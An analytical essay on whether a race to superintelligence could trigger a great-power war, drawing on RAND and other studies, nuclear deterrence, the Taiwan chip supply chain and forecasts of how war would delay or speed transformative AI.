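*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most systematic case that a race to superintelligence could cause a war. It starts from two beliefs that lead some Americans to favour a race. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. The second is that governments are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence would mean. The paper argues that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, but it doesn't argue that the beliefs are true.

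A decisive advantage would require a leap in military power too sudden for rivals to catch up, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. If China and Russia expected an American project to do both, they would see it as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, and hope that the United States would limit its response. American rhetoric could add to their fear. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

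Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't realise how important superintelligence is. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- It hides how close it is. That would be hard, because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning. This requires a very close race, which would leave no spare time to make the technology safe.

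Spying could reduce the risk of war by helping a rival keep up with the United States, but it would also deny the United States the lead it is racing to gain. Better security would protect that lead and so give the rival more reason to attack.

They also cite war games in which players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is some evidence that the logic occurs to people under pressure. But players don't have to live through the wars they start, so the games probably exaggerate how willing real leaders would be to fight.

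The argument is harder to apply to transformative AI in general. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up militarily. Those states would then have much less reason to attack.

They don't think a race is inevitable, because they believe each side would prefer mutual restraint even to winning. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If winning were worth 15 instead of 2, each would want to race whatever the other did. The argument therefore depends on the winner also facing serious dangers, such as losing control of the system.

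*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying.

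A threat of sabotage requires much less trust than a treaty, but it works only if governments are willing to carry it out. If it fails to deter even once, the sabotage could lead to retaliation and start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, connects this to the commitment problem. It estimates a more than 50% chance that the first country to build superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. Such a country could break any earlier agreement without fear of punishment. If it could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone, they would much rather accept than risk nuclear war. The lack of such a guarantee makes an attack tempting.

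### Why RAND researchers think it is low

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, of the research organisation RAND, studied the same problem and were much less alarmed. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, as does a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Neither abstract gives a number, so "low" could mean anything from a remote possibility to several percent.

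Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the RAND report:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different forms of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The first three variables correspond roughly to the quantities in the table above. The fourth is missing from Powell's simple model, where a stronger state always exploits its strength. But Britain and France would have far less reason than China to fear an American breakthrough, even if it shifted the balance of power against them just as much. The fourth variable also covers demands, since leaders may expect a stronger rival to make ruinous ones instead of attacking, and a demand backed by overwhelming force could be nearly as bad as an attack.

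The RAND researchers think the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Slow adoption would make an attack less likely, because a trailing country could still hope to catch up. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to expect a smaller lead: armies at war constantly adapt to each other, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win.

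Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI first. One plausible reason is that a state with a working system no longer has to guess what the technology can do. It might also use the system to attack with fewer resources and a better chance of success.

If this is right, much of the danger comes too late to count as war before transformative AI, because a state can defend a monopoly on AGI only after AGI exists. Such a war could still come before transformative AI if the term refers to visible change across the world rather than the existence of a capable enough system.

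### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end the vulnerability that has restrained nuclear powers since the Cold War (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, 2025). A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a country with a huge economic and military lead can't safely invade it. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons.

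To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If there were, for example, only 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%.

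The defender could also make the task harder by adding decoys, moving weapons at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. An enemy could get around a missile shield by delivering bombs by other means, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Fearon points out that drug traffickers already get large quantities of contraband past determined governments.

This is strong evidence against a quick and reliable victory over a well-prepared nuclear power, but weaker evidence about the most extreme forms of superintelligence. Fearon admits that he has no answer to a system that could manipulate or control an enemy's leaders, though he dismisses this as fanciful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident. They compare people trying to judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power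 to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect everything a country values. Fearon thinks AI could help a country seize limited territory, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Neither side's survival would be at stake at first, so each might expect the other to back down. Countermeasures could remove much of this advantage, but a country might act before its rival had time to build them.

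### Why sabotage may not work

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, criticised the proposal for mutual sabotage soon after it came out. A later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their main objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious time to attack, since AI improves continuously and nobody knows which model will be decisive.

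These objections make a preventive war less likely, but they also make the deterrent less effective. A country that doesn't expect its rivals to attack has little reason to slow down. It could then get close to a decisive advantage, and a desperate rival might launch an attack it had earlier dismissed as hopeless.

Hidden attacks are more plausible than missile strikes. In the same RAND collection, Mueller's list of possible methods includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, and the targets include data centres, power supplies and researchers. Some of these methods cost so little that a government might try them even if they were unlikely to succeed. It might also hope that nobody could prove who was responsible.

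An attack like this could lead to a great-power war if the victim retaliated with military force, but it would not be one by itself. The chance that China or the United States sabotages the other's AI industry should therefore be much higher than the chance that they go to war over it.

Governments can make attacks less tempting by protecting the targets. The RAND report that Clark quotes recommends dispersed and reinforced data centres with spare capacity, so that progress doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise prioritise avoiding a strategic disaster over winning the race. But protection is expensive, and Mueller warns that it may achieve little if an attacker can attack an undefended part of the industry instead.

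China may not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and try to put AI to use faster than the United States. Destroying American laboratories would then remove a useful source of technology. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could take effective control of a system built by a private company.

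### Attacks on weapons programmes

Governments have sometimes attacked other countries' weapons programmes to prevent a future threat, even when they couldn't be sure how close it was. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

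But none of those countries had nuclear weapons, and great-power rivals have been much more careful. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and it didn't try to preserve its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union. This is a fairly direct test of whether a state will fight to keep a monopoly, though it is only one case.

President Eisenhower still thought about preventive war in 1953, when the Soviet arsenal was small. Powell quotes a letter in which Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at "the most propitious moment". Eisenhower expected deterrence to work, but feared that continuing to pay for it could be worse than fighting. The cost of an endless AI arms race could likewise tempt a state to start a war.

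Preventive wars between great powers were much more common before nuclear weapons. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He may have used the term too broadly, but fear of a rival's growing strength clearly contributed to several of these wars, including the First World War.

AI development is harder to attack than a nuclear programme, but rivals may have a stronger reason to attack it. A bomb programme has a limited number of specialised sites, whereas AI companies use many data centres that also serve ordinary customers. AI's peaceful uses also make an attack harder to justify. However, a country that builds a nuclear bomb usually gains protection from invasion, while a country with superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else. A government that expected a rival to dominate it could take risks that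 no government has taken to stop a nuclear reactor.

### What leaders would have to believe

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) take both sides seriously, but doubt that governments would start a preventive war over AI as things stand. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so many politicians will dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and the authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless.

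But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI had begun an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The disagreement is therefore more about whether leaders would believe in time that a rival was about to dominate them, and think that an attack could help, than about what they would do if they knew.

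An invented example shows how much two reasonable people's estimates could differ. Each percentage is the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Pessimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| A state that is behind believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage | 70% | 20% |
| It expects the rival to use that advantage against it | 70% | 30% |
| It decides that an attack is worth the risk | 50% | 20% |
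| The attack leads to direct fighting between great powers | 60% | 30% |
| War by this route | 15% | 0.4% |

The pessimist's final estimate is about forty times the sceptic's, although their estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of 3.5. If the sceptic adopted the pessimist's estimate for the first step alone, their estimate of the chance of war would rise from 0.4% to 1.3%.

Evidence about what leaders believed in 2026 is limited. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is ahead of China. This shows he thinks winning would be very valuable, but a politician could use the same slogan about any important industry, so it doesn't show that he expects superintelligence soon or thinks second place would threaten the country's survival. A commission that advises Congress on China went further in 2024 and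 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, though Congress and the president can ignore its advice.

American companies are ahead, so Chinese leaders' beliefs matter more to whether one country attacks to stop the other's breakthrough. According to Rendall and colleagues, China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American progress closely and to have the spies and analysts to do it well. But it also reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. For now, that doubt probably makes a Chinese attack less likely.

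Governments' doubt about superintelligence could disappear quickly. METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the sort of evidence that might change a government's mind, and intelligence agencies may know much more than the public. A leader could also come to believe in superintelligence for bad reasons, such as a company's exaggerated claims, and a false alarm like that could cause a war just as easily as a real breakthrough.

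Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Leaders need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but understanding it may make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would be unsafe, since they would probably find out later, with less time to think. It would be more useful to tell them about the power of the technology together with the limits of what an attack could achieve and the strength of nuclear deterrence.

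### Whether a longer wait makes it worse

The risk that AI provokes a war should depend on how close transformative AI seems, not on how many years have passed, so a twenty-year wait could cause less alarm than a five-year one. A false belief that a breakthrough was close could also create this risk decades before transformative AI arrives.

It is less clear whether alarmed governments would be safer if transformative AI arrived quickly or slowly. In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI. She compares such a period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks faster progress would be safer if governments could observe it, partly because AGI might then help them predict how a crisis would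 develop.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes almost the opposite view in his chapter. He expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do nearly every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks this speed will lead companies and governments to cut corners on safety and could leave them unable to manage the crises that follow. Fearon also finds it plausible that short timelines would increase the risk of a panicked response.

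Powell's model mostly supports Brundage and Fearon, because a large change in power is harder to bargain over when it happens quickly. But the model assumes both sides can see the change coming. If a breakthrough took only a few weeks, a rival might not notice it or organise an attack in time. A breakthrough that took a year or two could be more dangerous, because the rival would have time to attack but not to adjust to the change in power.

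Kreps's argument also relies heavily on governments and leading companies being able to observe things like test results and the scale of training. If competition makes companies more secretive, as seems likely, the fast approach she recommends could be as confusing as the slow one she fears. And a clearer view of a rival's progress won't calm a government if it shows that the rival is about to win.

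### AI in a military crisis

Less advanced AI could also help start a war, even if no leader believed in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI will speed up military operations and leave leaders with less time to decide in a crisis. A government might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, especially if it feared that an attack would kill its leaders first. Several countries have said they will keep humans in charge of this decision. But during the Cold War, the Soviet Union built "dead hand", a partly automated system for launching a retaliatory strike.

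AI might also make nuclear forces seem more vulnerable by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile launchers. Powell shows how this could cause a war even without a long-term change in power. Suppose a state's chance of winning is p + f if it attacks first and p − f if its enemy does. No division of the benefits will satisfy both sides if:

2f(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 20% of the benefits, for example, moving first has to raise a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points compared with moving second. Fearon's doubts about a successful nuclear first strike apply here too, but leaders who wrongly believed such a strike could succeed might still launch early for fear of losing their weapons.

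AI could also make it harder to judge who would win. Governments can count an enemy's missiles much more easily than they can measure the quality of its software. A secret cyberattack might already have disabled some of the enemy's weapons. If each side thought it had a hidden advantage, both might refuse to compromise, which is Fearon's other explanation for war. Officials could make this worse by trusting an AI system's summary of events too much.

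The same uncertainty could make leaders more careful. Fearon suggests that if each side feared the other had broken into its military networks, neither could be sure that a complicated attack would work. He calls this a mild force for peace. Kreps hopes that AI will help leaders understand how an enemy would interpret their actions. Mueller argues that wars have almost never begun by accident, so a malfunction is more likely to create a crisis than to start a war without any human decision.

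Which effect is stronger will probably depend on where armed forces use AI first. Systems that analyse intelligence could give leaders more time to decide, while systems that choose targets or recommend a launch could leave them less. This danger, unlike a panic over superintelligence, would tend to grow the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, because armed forces would have more years to install such systems and more crises in which to rely on them.

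## How a war would change when transformative AI arrives

A war over Taiwan would probably delay transformative AI, because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on factories there. The delay could last months or many years, depending mostly on whether the factories survive. But a war could also bring transformative AI sooner, if frightened governments poured money into developing it.

### From a blockade to a chip shortage

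An AI chip needs three scarce components, which the research group Epoch AI tracks in *AI Chip Components*:

- advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that hold the processors
- high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors
- advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one working chip

The Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all the leading-edge wafer production and packaging in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). South Korea has two of the three main memory makers. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore cut off wafers and packaging, two of the three components needed to finish a chip. An older figure from ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, put Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips at 92%. The United States had none in 2022.

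TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, but the United States still depends on Taiwan. Nvidia's first AI wafer from the new factory had to go to Taiwan for packaging, TechSpot reports. TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion on twelve Arizona factories, along with packaging plants, according to Live in the Future. That could eventually give the United States most of what it needs, but the Stimson Center expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

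Other factories couldn't easily fill the gap. Stratechery reports that TSMC's chief executive has said the AI industry is short of chips, not power, so there is little spare capacity even in peacetime. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

A blockade would at least leave Taiwan's factories standing, and exports could resume soon after it ended. But the factories might have to stop work during the blockade, because Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas, which arrives by ship. TSMC could easily afford the price increase when the 2026 war in Iran made gas in Asia about 70% more expensive, since its energy bill is under 3% of its revenue, but a blockade might prevent the gas from arriving at all.

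An invasion of Taiwan would probably do lasting damage to its chip industry. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of the industry in a shooting war. The United States might do so deliberately. A speaker at the Hoover Institution described disabling or destroying the factories as an option for an American president. Even if China captured the factories intact, it would need TSMC's engineers to cooperate, because much of the company's success depends on knowledge that only a few people have.

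### What the remaining computers could do

A cut-off would stop new chips from arriving, but existing ones would keep running. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the power of about 20 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100s' worth was probably in use. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so most of it is a long way from Taiwan.

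The main loss would be growth in AI computing power. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that sales of new computing power grow about 2.5-fold each year. If that continued, the stock would reach the equivalent of about 137 million H100s by the end of 2027 and 345 million by the end of 2028. If the supply of new AI chips were completely cut off at the end of 2027, the world would have 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had after one year, and 16% after two.

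AI could still improve without new chips, because better algorithms get more out of existing ones. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post that simulates how an invasion would affect the AI race, uses an estimate that algorithms and extra computing power have each contributed about half of past progress. On that basis, a complete halt in chip supply would halve the speed of progress, so a six-month blockade would delay AI by three months and a 20-month halt would delay it by ten.

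Those estimates of the delay could be too low, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. But if AI systems were already doing most of the research when the war began, they might find better algorithms fast enough to make up for much of the lost hardware. A war in 2029 might therefore delay AI less than the same war in 2027.

### How long replacement factories would take

Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. The essay on Taiwan war timelines cites one report estimating that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that microprocessor production would be at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

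The 20-month estimate looks optimistic if the factories are gone. A rival could match TSMC's technology and still need years to match its output. TSMC has been expanding in Arizona for years, even with its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers available to help.

The 15-year estimate is probably too pessimistic for AI, even if it is right about chips in general. AI chips are so profitable that their makers could outbid almost everyone else for the remaining factories. Phones, cars and household appliances would run short first. A government at war might also reserve capacity for AI, though it would need chips for missiles and radar as well.

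If a halt delays AI by about half its length, a 15-year halt would push transformative AI back by seven and a half years. That is a long delay compared with the two or three years that Demis Hassabis expects AGI to take, but a proportionally smaller one for someone who already expects to wait 20 years or more.

### Damage beyond the chip factories

In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, power cuts and flooding from the fire-fighting. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that the strikes impaired two of the three sites in Amazon's Emirati region, which strained a backup system designed to cope with losing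 one.

Amazon first said recovery would take at least a day. In September it announced it couldn't restore data held only at one of the Emirati sites, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, as Haranas reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Cheap drones can evidently disable an expensive data centre for months. But the disruption stayed local because many customers could move their work to other regions. The damaged sites weren't AI data centres, so the attacks did little direct harm to AI research.

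The strikes may have done more harm by frightening investors. OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for a planned data-centre complex in the Emirates by September, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). But Epoch AI doubts the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while total spending on chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion.

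The war also blocked about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. In April, Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers and keep producing. Later sales suggest it was right, since the total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

All this is reassuring about a war on the edge of the AI supply chain, but a war over Taiwan would hit its centre. It would also involve China, which makes many of the ordinary parts inside data centres. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, warns that the world could become heavily reliant on Chinese suppliers of basic chips, and that such weaknesses can take years to fix. Even if American factories made enough AI processors, companies could then be left waiting for the simpler components around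 them.

A war would also leave less money for AI. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of GDP. Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects that banks would cut lending for trade with China for fear of sanctions. These cuts could disrupt more than $270 billion of trade even if no sanctions followed.

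These delays would overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. A company that can't buy chips loses little when it also can't borrow money to buy them. The shortage of money would matter more later, when somebody had to pay for new factories.

### Which country would lose more

China would probably suffer more than the United States from a chip shortage. Epoch AI traced how chips feed into the wider economy and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply. The essay on Taiwan war timelines treats this as less certain, since China's factories might keep running through a war that cut off American imports. But if Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, surviving factories wouldn't help China much for several years.

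A halt in supply would also leave the United States with its existing lead in computing power, which weakens one possible motive for an attack. China could slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan, but it would also slow its own AI and still be behind. It might gain more by threatening to cut off supply. The essay suggests that China could use a blockade to win a settlement that loosened American export controls or gave it access to TSMC's technology.

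In a war between Russia and NATO, the main danger to chip supply would be damage to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The war wouldn't directly threaten Taiwan's factories, and it would give European governments good reason to spend more on military AI.

### Whether a war could speed AI up

A government at war could speed up AI most quickly by diverting computing power from other uses. This would be fairly easy to organise in the United States, because five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

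OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the American government gave a single project of that size all the AI computing power in the United States, the project would have about five to seven times as much as before. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, so the increase would equal roughly 14 to 17 months of normal growth. That could offset the effect of a long blockade. But the government could do it only once, and it would have to shut down most of the country's other AI services, including ones its own armed forces might need.

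Governments might also relax the rules on building power stations and data centres, or drop safety tests that delay new models. The essay on Taiwan war timelines predicts secret "Manhattan Projects" and little room for safety research if leaders come to see AI as decisive during a war. It also says the two sides might sabotage each other so thoroughly that AGI would arrive much later.

The Second World War is the best-known example of a war that accelerated technology. American government spending on research rose more than tenfold between 1940 and 1945, and the results included the atomic bomb, better radar and mass-produced penicillin. The Office of Scientific Research and Development ran much of this work. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places that received more of the office's money were still producing more patents in the 1970s,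 and that American invention as a whole shifted towards the fields it had supported.

This is good evidence that wartime money can push research in a chosen direction, but weaker evidence that the war made technology advance faster overall. Comparing places that got more money with places that got less doesn't show what would have happened in peacetime. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948, as factories struggled with shortages and sudden changes in what they had to make. The war also interrupted the training of scientists. Vannevar Bush, who ran the research office, estimated in 1945 that about 150,000 students had missed out on science and technology degrees.

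There are two strong reasons to expect less from wartime spending on AI. The first is that AI is already heavily funded. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, whereas spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026 is equivalent to about 3%. A government today would struggle even to double the budget for AI, whereas in 1942 it could multiply the budget for nuclear physics many times over.

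Money can't quickly buy chips that nobody is able to make. The closest wartime parallel is rubber. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber, and American production of synthetic rubber grew from almost nothing in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1944. Chip production would probably grow more slowly, though if it could grow that fast, a war might delay AI by only a year or two. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the raw materials were available at home. A new chip factory needs specialised machines from several countries and workers who may take years to train.

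A war over Taiwan might also be too short for a crash AI programme to achieve much. The rearmament afterwards could matter more. If both sides came out of the war convinced that AI would decide the next one, they might spend heavily on it for decades, much as the superpowers did on missiles and nuclear weapons.

### Why the date of the war matters

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, 2023) gives a 30% chance that war would prevent transformative AGI from arriving by 2043 if the world were otherwise on course to build it. The paper defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

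In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a great-power war might also make transformative AGI more likely, and that the paper's method didn't easily allow for this. When Sanders asked how likely an invasion of Taiwan was to have that effect, the reader suggested "maybe 20%", with higher odds if the war started by about 2030 and odds near zero if it started in 2041.

The reader didn't explain why the date mattered, but it is probably because the harm from a war would come before the benefits. Chip supplies would collapse within weeks, while new factories and laboratories would take years to pay off. They would have 13 years to do so before 2043 if the war came in 2030, but only two if it came in 2041.

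A later war might do less harm if chip production has spread beyond Taiwan by then. Another critic argued that 30% was reasonable if production stayed concentrated there, but too high if the world had greatly expanded production, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AGI would require. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and accepted that the estimate might be too closely tied to where factories were when it was made. If TSMC's plans for Arizona succeed, the same invasion would do less damage to AI in 2035 than in 2028.

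For people who expect transformative AI within about three years, almost any war would come too late for new factories to help, like the reader's war in 2041, so only a transfer of existing computing power could make AI arrive sooner. People who expect a wait of 20 years have more reason to take a speed-up seriously. Even they should probably think a delay more likely, since the reader who suggested a speed-up gave it only a 20% chance.

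### Why a late arrival could be a sign of war

If war delays AI, people who see transformative AI arrive late are more likely to have lived through a war, partly because a war may have caused the delay. Suppose that, without a war, AI would arrive after four years in 800 of 1,000 possible futures and after ten years in the other 200. Suppose also that the annual risk of war is 1%, and that any war that starts before AI arrives delays it by six years.

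| When AI arrives | Futures without a war first | Futures with a war first | Share with a war first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 years | 769 | 0 | 0% |
| After 10 years | 181 | 31 | 15% |
| After 16 years | 0 | 19 | 100% |

Waiting ten years for AI instead of four raises the chance of war from 3.9% to 9.5%, or less than six percentage points. The table makes the increase look like 15 points because its second row includes 31 futures in which AI would have arrived after four years if a war had not delayed it. If wars usually sped AI up instead, an early arrival would be a sign of war, and the same comparison would make waiting look safer than it is.

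War and slower AI progress could also occur together without either causing the other. A decade of hostility between the United States and China might lead to tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow AI down, and might separately lead to a war.

A war's effect on AI doesn't change the chance that war comes first. In the example, that chance is 5%, because 50 of the 1,000 futures include a war before AI. It would still be 5% if each war delayed AI by sixty years, because the delay starts only after war has come first. The delay does change forecasts of when AI will arrive, but not by much when war is unlikely. The delay assumed in the example adds about four months to the average wait.

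Using a forecast of transformative AI's arrival that already includes delays from war would slightly overstate the chance that war comes first. Applying the 1% annual risk to the arrival dates in the table would give 5.3% instead of 5%, and the error would grow if wars were more likely or caused longer delays.

The forecast needs to include events short of a great-power war, because they can delay transformative AI and so leave more time for such a war to start first. Suppose a blockade of Taiwan ended without any fighting between American and Chinese forces, but lengthened the wait for AI from three years to five. Even if the blockade left relations between the two countries no worse and the annual chance of a great-power war stayed at 1%, the chance of one before AI would rise from 3.0% to 4.9%.

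## How forecasters combine war and AI timelines

Forecasters have rarely estimated the chance that a great-power war comes before transformative AI. More often, they have estimated related chances, such as the chance that war delays AI past a given date, or that a world war happens before AGI or within a few years after it. These estimates are useful only if the reader knows which wars and years each one covers.

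### War as an obstacle to AGI by 2043

The most detailed attempt, now mainly of historical interest, is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a 2023 essay contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, listed ten things that would all have to go right, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding an economic depression. They estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had gone right, then multiplied the estimates and got 0.4%.

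"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists avoiding a disruptive war as one of ten necessary conditions. In a world on course for transformative AGI, it estimates a 40% chance of a severe war breaking out by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war causes such a delay, and so a 70% chance that it doesn't.

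They based the 40% largely on other people's forecasts:

- Metaculus gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043 and a 23% chance of a world war by 2050.
- In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. The same yearly risk would produce a 36% chance over fifteen years.
- In three polls of international relations experts, an average of about 8% predicted a military conflict over Taiwan within a year. An 8% yearly risk would produce a 71% chance over fifteen years.

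The 71% figure deserves little weight because it is based on treating the share of experts who expect a war as a probability. The superforecasters' five-year window ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, but that is only weak evidence against a 14% forecast.

Before considering AI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They settled on 40% because they thought progress towards AGI would itself make war more likely. If an American company were close to AGI, for example, Russia's leaders might expect to lose their export markets and military standing, with little time to act.

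A severe war, as they define it, need not be a great-power war. Most of the 40% comes from the risk to Taiwan, and they thought even a bloodless Chinese takeover would badly disrupt the supply of chips. The same six superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the United States would try to sink Chinese ships if China invaded. If three-quarters of all severe wars involved direct fighting between great powers, the chance of a great-power war by the end of 2042 would be about 30%, or 1.8% a year from mid-2023. That is near the top of the range of 1% to 2% a year that the historical record suggests.

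### The same estimate on a shorter timeline

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the five years before that date. They told readers who expected it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of disruption.

A 40% risk over the 19.5 years from mid-2023 to the end of 2042 averages 2.6% a year. The table applies that rate to three arrival dates for transformative AI.

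| When AGI would arrive without a war | Chance of a severe war first | Delay needed to miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 12% | 14.5 years |
| Mid-2033 | 23% | 9.5 years |
| End of 2041 | 38% | 1 year |

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 therefore has reason to lower the 30% estimate of disruption, both because a war is less likely to start before AGI arrives and because even a ten-year delay would leave AGI well ahead of the deadline. Only the first reason affects the chance of war before transformative AI. The 30% figure depends on both, so it can't serve as an estimate of that chance.

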